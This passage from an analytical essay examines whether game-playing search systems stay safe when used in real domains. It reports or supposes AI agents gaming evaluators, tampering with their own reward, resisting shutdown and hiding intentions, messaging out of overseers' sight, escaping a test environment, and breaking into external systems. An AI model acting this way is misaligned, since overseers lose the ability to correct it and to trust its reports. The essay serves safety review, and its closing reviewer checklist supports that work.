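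Byrnes's second objection would apply even if the reward were perfect. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans with a learned value function, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations, as KataGo's was about rings of stones. Training corrects the value function only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward. He compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they think taking it is a bad plan, even though the drug would be highly rewarding. Some people with addictions even take medicine that blocks the reward.

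So far, developers have dealt with both problems by watching agents, switching them off and changing their reward or training. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working for some time and to produce impressive and profitable systems. The approach would fail once an agent could plan well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle and hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

He also argues that experience with language models is falsely reassuring here. They take much of their behaviour from human writing, so a friendly manner is some evidence of friendly behaviour in general. An agent shaped almost entirely by reward would lack this human influence, and might cooperate only while doing so increased its reward. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that specification failures will return as a serious problem because programmers write reward functions in code instead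 of ordinary language. Silver and Sutton's reward network might avoid part of this difficulty because it would use the user's own words, but it would have to interpret them correctly.

The events at OpenAI support Byrnes on some points but leave his main prediction open. Shutdown and repair did go wrong. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and the agents had a new board within days. But this failure came from poor communication between people and incomplete repairs. The investigators found no sign that agents were hiding from their developers to avoid being switched off, which is the situation Byrnes fears most. His prediction also concerns agents that learn almost everything from reward,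 while the OpenAI agents still learned mostly from human text.

### Silver's company

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to build such agents. In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver had founded Ineffable Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, the London company aims to create an "endlessly learning superintelligence", and Silver considers language models limited because they depend on human knowledge.

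Lightspeed and Sequoia led the company's $1.1 billion funding round in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026). Other investors included Nvidia, Google and a British government fund. Fortune (2026) calls it Europe's largest ever seed investment. Google and Nvidia are also suppliers to the company, which in June chose Google Cloud to provide its computing on Nvidia's latest chips, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026).

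*Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, a profile in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, lists robotics and power grids among the intended uses. A descendant of the game-playing programs would take far more consequential actions there than in any board game. The press reports cover the company's aims, funding and staff, but give no details of a working system, its rewards or the limits on its actions.

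The profile also describes agents that keep learning inside world models, which are internal simulations like MuZero's learned dynamics model. Sutton, who co-founded a separate company called Oak Lab, doubts that any simulator can be good enough. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations.

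If Sutton is right, such an agent would have to keep learning after its release, unlike AlphaDev's sorting code, which stays fixed. It might behave differently a month after passing a test, so its operators would have to keep testing it for as long as it ran.

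## Which safety arguments survive the change of domain

One argument for worrying about these transfers is that they remove what makes a Go program harmless, which is that its moves change nothing outside the game. The program's search does not depend on what the moves stand for, so it keeps its optimizing power when engineers give the moves effects outside the game.

The argument is right about the game and the search, but less "optimizing power" carries over to a new domain than the argument implies.

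### What engineers reuse

If someone connected AlphaZero's Go network to 361 valves in a plant, one for each point on the board, the program would open them in the order of moves in a strong game of Go. This might damage the plant, but probably no more than a random sequence would, because the network is skilled only at Go. Engineers have had to rebuild most of the system to make it skilled in a new domain. AlphaTensor needed a new kind of network, MuZero-RC needed a new way of scoring, and both needed new training data. AlphaChip did not use tree search.

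Engineers therefore reuse a method for building an optimizer. Connecting a Go engine to a plant would not turn it into a dangerous controller, so the objection answers the worry about existing Go programs. It leaves the worry about the method mostly unanswered, because engineers who apply the method to a power grid want a strong optimizer for power grids and will keep training until they have one.

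A stronger objection is that a planner can compare only the futures that its state and model represent. AlphaTensor's state is a three-dimensional array of numbers. It has no entry for the electricity the program uses or the people who will read its results, so no move can score higher by affecting them. Whether this makes a system safe depends on how the harm would arise.

### Chosen means and side effects

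A harm is a means if the system selects an action because the harm, or the step that causes it, raises the score, and a side effect if it accompanies a high-scoring action but adds nothing to the score. For example, a controller rewarded for a low reading on a building's electricity meter might find settings that make the meter under-report. The false reading is a means because it raises the reward. If the settings it selects also wear out the pumps, that wear is a side effect.

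An agent can choose an action as a means to a higher score only if something links the two. In a live planner, the model can supply this link by predicting the low reading. Trial and error can also supply it. The AI CUDA Engineer did not have to understand its evaluator's memory, because kernels that happened to exploit it scored well and were kept. The link can also be very crude. In the building trials, the cooling agent learned to exploit a disagreement between two temperature sensors, although it had no concept of a faulty sensor.

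In its standard form, AlphaTensor has no such link to anything outside the tensor it is decomposing. Its simulator does subtraction and its reward counts moves, so it couldn't choose to mislead a reviewer even with a thousand times as much search. The objection therefore succeeds for harms of this kind.

This protection weakens as systems become more general. *General agents need world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned a model of its environment if it comes close enough to optimal performance on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals. Engineers therefore can't assume that a widely competent agent has no model of its surroundings. The theorem does not cover a program with a single goal, such as MuZero-RC, whose model can be accurate for its own task and useless for everything else.

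Search can cause side effects without a model. Suppose a system divides 100 units of a resource between two uses, A and B, and its score counts only A. If it tries n uniformly random divisions and keeps the one with the highest score, B gets 100/(n + 1) units on average. That is 50 units with one candidate, about 9 with ten and 1 with 99. More search leaves less for B even though nothing in the search represents B.

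Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, bases his case against fixed objectives on omissions and mistakes like this. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he argues that the usual approach of giving a machine an objective to optimize will become less and less tenable in real applications, because people can't specify their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes machines that are uncertain about the true objective and therefore defer to people. In a talk that begins with Lee Sedol's match, Russell remarks that the real world is "much bigger, much more complicated than the Go board". For AlphaGo, the board is the whole world and winning is the whole objective, so nothing is left out.

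None of the deployed systems described here has the kind of uncertainty Russell proposes. The building agent came closest, since it avoided settings whose effects its ten networks predicted differently. But it had no uncertainty about whether saving energy was the right aim.

Recommendations can have harmful side effects even when each one is correct. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern cites route-planning apps, which people in Los Angeles and elsewhere blame for worse traffic. He mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. Suppose 4,000 drivers can take either of two routes, each with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

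Now suppose an app finds a short cut that joins the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. The first driver to use it gets home in about 40 minutes. Once everyone uses it, all 4,000 cars are on both narrow roads and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can do better alone, because a trip that used a wide road would take 85 minutes. By giving each driver the fastest available route, the app has made everyone's trip 15 minutes longer.

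Safeguards also work differently against the two kinds of harm. If an operator sets a limit that prevents a side effect, the system gains nothing by causing it some other way. If the harm was a means to a higher score, the system will tend to find a way around the limit wherever its actions allow.

### How much of the board game is left

The table below compares six of the transfers with a board game. The last column describes what the deployed result can affect, because almost every search is harmless while it runs on its own computer.

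| Task | Fixed list of moves | Complete simulator | Exact score | No effect outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (AlphaTensor) | Yes, though often more than 10^12 moves | Yes | For correctness, but not speed | None until people run the algorithm |
| Sorting code (AlphaDev) | Yes, a few kinds of instruction | Yes | For correctness of short sorts, but not speed | No: the code runs on millions of computers |
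| Video compression (MuZero-RC) | Yes, 256 settings | The real encoder in training, a learned model in search | No: PSNR, a proxy | No: changes the videos people watch |
| Chip floorplanning (AlphaChip) | Yes, about 900 positions per macro | For positions, but not timing or power | No: a proxy cost | No: permanent after manufacture |
| Data-centre scheduling (AlphaEvolve's rule) | No: any code within one function | Approximate, from past records | No: results on simulated workloads | No: affects jobs across Google's fleet |
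| Driving (TreeIRL) | Yes, five commands | No: other drivers never react | No: hand-written rules and likeness to human driving | No: moves a car on public roads |

Five of the six cases keep a fixed list of moves, but matrix multiplication is the only one whose outputs have no outside effect until somebody decides to use them. Useful applications are designed to remove that separation. The fixed list is easy to keep, but it protects people only if every sequence of moves on it is acceptable. For example, the car's five commands could add up to the hardest braking the planner allowed.

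Results can still be scored exactly in only two of the six tasks, where the output is a piece of mathematics or a very short program. In the other four, people need a further reason to trust the result.

### Three senses of "narrow"

People often find it reassuring to call such systems narrow, a word that can describe the domain a system trained on, what its state and model can represent, or the actions it has permission to take. A system can be narrow in one of these ways without being narrow in the others, and each kind of narrowness protects against different risks.

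Narrow training contributed little to the safety of any of these deployments. A Go network would have no skill with valves because it was trained only on Go, but nobody planned to use one to control them. Within the domain a network was trained on, narrow training mostly causes failures, such as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones.

Narrow knowledge prevents an agent from choosing many harmful strategies, but it makes harmful side effects more likely. MuZero-RC cannot plan ways to win over viewers because it has no model of them. For the same reason, it allocated bits to the transitions in a slideshow instead of the slides. TreeIRL's planner had no model of how the driver behind might react to its braking, so it could neither exploit that reaction nor allow for it. A traffic app that could predict the jam it was about to cause could use that prediction to avoid it.

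Safety came mostly from limits on what the systems could do. MuZero-RC returns one number per frame, and any VP9 player can play the result. The Borg rule is an even better test of this, because AlphaEvolve's language models have very broad training and knowledge. Their output was acceptable because the rule could only rank machines already able to run the job, and because engineers could read it.

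In two deployments, none of the three was sufficient. AlphaChip's permitted actions include many poor layouts, so safety depended on the design software and the engineers who could reject them. On the road, the car depended on its safety driver. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had a narrow assignment, which is a fourth thing people might mean by the word and the weakest protection of the four.

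### Tools and agents

If limits on action matter so much, an obvious proposal is to let the program calculate and leave every action to a person. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions of a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would maximize some parameter. A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action.

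Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best. He also listed Rybka, a leading chess program of the time, as software that people can easily set up as a tool. He argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action. A tool may misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but it has no reason to trick anyone, because no part of it is instructed to bring about high-scoring outcomes in the world.

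AlphaZero fits this description well. Its search produces visit counts, and separate software can either play the most visited move or print it for a person to study. The distinction is less clear for the outputs of the later systems. AlphaDev worked as a tool, since people read and rewrote the program it produced, but other software now runs that code with nobody reviewing the results. A person who took ten seconds to approve each of MuZero-RC's settings would need 25 minutes for a five-second clip.

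The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the calculation itself can be dangerous. A powerful search for a plan that meets some criterion may return one that meets it in a way nobody intended, and a user may carry it out without noticing the problem. Gwern quotes Bostrom's view that such plans "come into view" once the software is capable enough. Gwern also cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool's summary may omit a plan's most important drawback or make the plan look as attractive as possible.

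Milder versions of both problems have already occurred in systems without great intelligence. AlphaEvolve returned functions with impossible scores, and AlphaTensor's lists of coefficients contain no warning about rounding error. How bad an unintended answer can be depends on what the candidates can express. The worst set of coefficients that passes AlphaTensor's check is slow or inaccurate, whereas a bad program could delete a user's files, and a bad plan for a company or an army could do almost anything. Bostrom's argument is therefore weak for the tensor game and gets stronger as the candidates can express more.

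The same test applies to *Tools want to become agents*, which argues that the best plan makes good use of the user's resources. The AI is an unusually effective resource, so a tool may recommend letting the AI act. But a planner can recommend this only if its plans can include using the AI, which isn't possible when the plan is a route through a road network or an order for placing chip macros.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to develop as a collection of services that each perform a task, with no need for a single agent that pursues its own goals. He argues that optimizing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, and that strong optimization can constrain what a system does. These transfers fit his picture fairly well. Google has used separate systems for video, chips and scheduling, and none became a general agent as it improved.

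Sorting code also illustrates Drexler's point about constraint, because the more strongly a search optimizes for a short program, the less room the program has to do anything except sort. This constraint helps only when the score covers what people care about. In the example with uses A and B, strong optimization leaves B with nothing. A bounded task can also have unbounded effects if millions of computers depend on the result. Drexler devotes a chapter to the risks of the services model and accepts that systems driven by reinforcement learning remain potentially dangerous.

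Gwern thinks tools will become agents because agents are more useful. One of his reasons is speed. If a human check takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the pace, so the owner gains more from removing the human as the algorithm improves. He also argues that an agent can always imitate a tool by declining to act, so the best agent performs at least as well as the best tool. This is true of performance, given enough data for the agent to learn when not to act, but it does not show that the agent is as safe as the tool.

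Google's cooling system followed the path Gwern describes, from making recommendations to operating the equipment directly. Borg is a counterexample, because Google chose readable code over deep reinforcement learning. The pressure to remove human approval seems to depend on how often it is needed. AlphaDev's search took two days and the review about eleven weeks, so an instant search would have saved less than 3% of the total time. But the library needed only one review, and nobody had much to gain by skipping it, whereas a cooling plant needs a new decision every five minutes.

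Gwern's other main argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent, because the system can select what to compute and which data to learn from. MCTS, for example, selects which positions to examine, but it does this entirely inside the computation. A program can control its own search and still only print its answer, so engineers can get much of this benefit without connecting the program to an actuator.

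*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a more recent statement of the case on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems become more driven and more agent-like as developers train them to be effective. Its examples are language models, including one that got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. AlphaZero's history does not show the same tendency, since more training made it stronger at chess but gave it no new kinds of move. The claim is about systems that can already take many kinds of action, and it is much more plausible for them.

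### Would a planner take over its own reward?

One safety argument about reinforcement learning is that an agent may interfere with its own reward. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered an ideal agent that can alter its own inputs. If such an agent maximizes reward, it can easily feed itself the highest reward available. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain "arbitrary power" to intervene in its reward.

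Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) develop this into a longer argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Suppose a screen shows a number from 0 to 1 for how well a factory is running, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's observations so far don't settle whether its reward depends on the factory or on the number the camera reads. The agent can find out by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. If its reward rises, it can keep collecting the maximum however the factory is running. People would try to remove the card, so the agent gains by stopping them, and it can always use more resources to make its control of the camera a little more secure.

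In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The 2022 paper depends on six assumptions, and the systems derived from games do not meet most of them.

| Assumption, in brief | Do the game-derived systems meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | No. Their models cover only their own task, and MuZero's is poor even there for unusual moves |
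| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on the result | No. They explore through random noise and a bonus for little-visited moves |
| It has no strong bias against explaining reward by the physical mechanism that delivers it | No. They cannot represent that mechanism at all |
| Testing the two explanations costs little | No. No permitted move performs the test |
| Its actions are rich enough that whatever is possible in theory is probably possible for it | No. Even 10^33 tensor moves are all of one kind |
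| It can beat a weaker agent at a game if winning is possible | Usually, within the game it trained on |

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* also notes that the argument does not hold for simple AI with restricted actions, but adds that internet access could open up many complex actions. It explains the final assumption by saying that beating an advanced AI would be no easier than beating AlphaGo at Go. That comparison is weaker now that an adversary that loses to human amateurs has beaten KataGo. This result doesn't refute the assumption, which is about far more capable agents, but it shows that superhuman average play isn't enough to meet it.

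Drexler raises a different objection, that reinforcement learning systems do not seek rewards. Training software uses the reward to adjust a network, and the finished network may contain nothing that represents it. This describes AlphaChip's policy network well. It fits MuZero less well, because MuZero's search explicitly adds up predicted rewards and favours the moves with the highest totals. If its model ever predicted that a move would corrupt the points counter in its favour, the search would tend to select that move. The limited model and limited set of moves prevent this today, rather than anything in the search that rules out cheating.

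Board games have another protective feature, which is that each game ends with a fixed result and the next one starts afresh. Cohen and colleagues' 2021 paper proposes an "unambitious" agent, which learns that changes to the outside world cannot affect its reward and so has no incentive to make them. Go has a similar protection without special design, but it is easy to lose.

A small change to MuZero-RC could remove this feature. Its score compares each encoding with a running average of earlier ones. One deliberately terrible encoding would count as a single loss but lower the average, so ordinary encodings would count as wins for some time afterwards. MuZero-RC gains nothing from this because training credits each encoding only with its own result. An agent that maximized its total score over many encodings would benefit from this tactic, even with the same 256 settings and the same scoring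 formula.

The theory does not apply to these systems, but it shows which upgrades would bring them closer to meeting its assumptions. A planner that gained a language model's knowledge, permission to run commands and a reward that accumulates over months would meet several of those assumptions, even if it was developed from a Go program.

### Questions for a reviewer

Somebody has to decide whether to approve each new transfer. The following questions apply whichever algorithm the engineers use.

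1. **What can the outputs change?** The answer should include every device, program and person that acts on an output without checking it, as well as any flaws in the surrounding software that would let the system do more.
2. **What is the worst sequence of permitted moves?** Engineers usually set limits on single actions. They should also calculate what happens if the system repeats its most extreme action as often as it can.
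3. **What does the score leave out that competes with what it counts?** Accuracy competes with speed, and spare capacity competes with efficiency. Someone should measure the omitted quantities before and after the change, since more search may reduce them further.
4. **Can any action reach the scorer?** This covers sensors, the evaluator's memory, language models that act as judges, and users who report how satisfied they are.
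5. **What links outside effects to the score?** If the model or the training rewards contain such a link, the system can learn to use those effects as means. If they contain none, side effects are the main concern.
6. **Over what period does reward accumulate?** A system that can gain tomorrow from what it damages today needs stricter limits than one whose score is final after each task.
7. **Who checks the results, and can they keep up?** A review that works for one sorting routine a year may be worthless for a thousand new programs a week.
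8. **Who chooses the inputs?** If a rival or an attacker can influence them, the average failure rate from ordinary tests says little about the failures that person could cause.
9. **Which changes would require a new review?** Adding a command, a more general model, a longer planning horizon or learning after release could each invalidate an earlier answer, even if the system's name and purpose stay the same.
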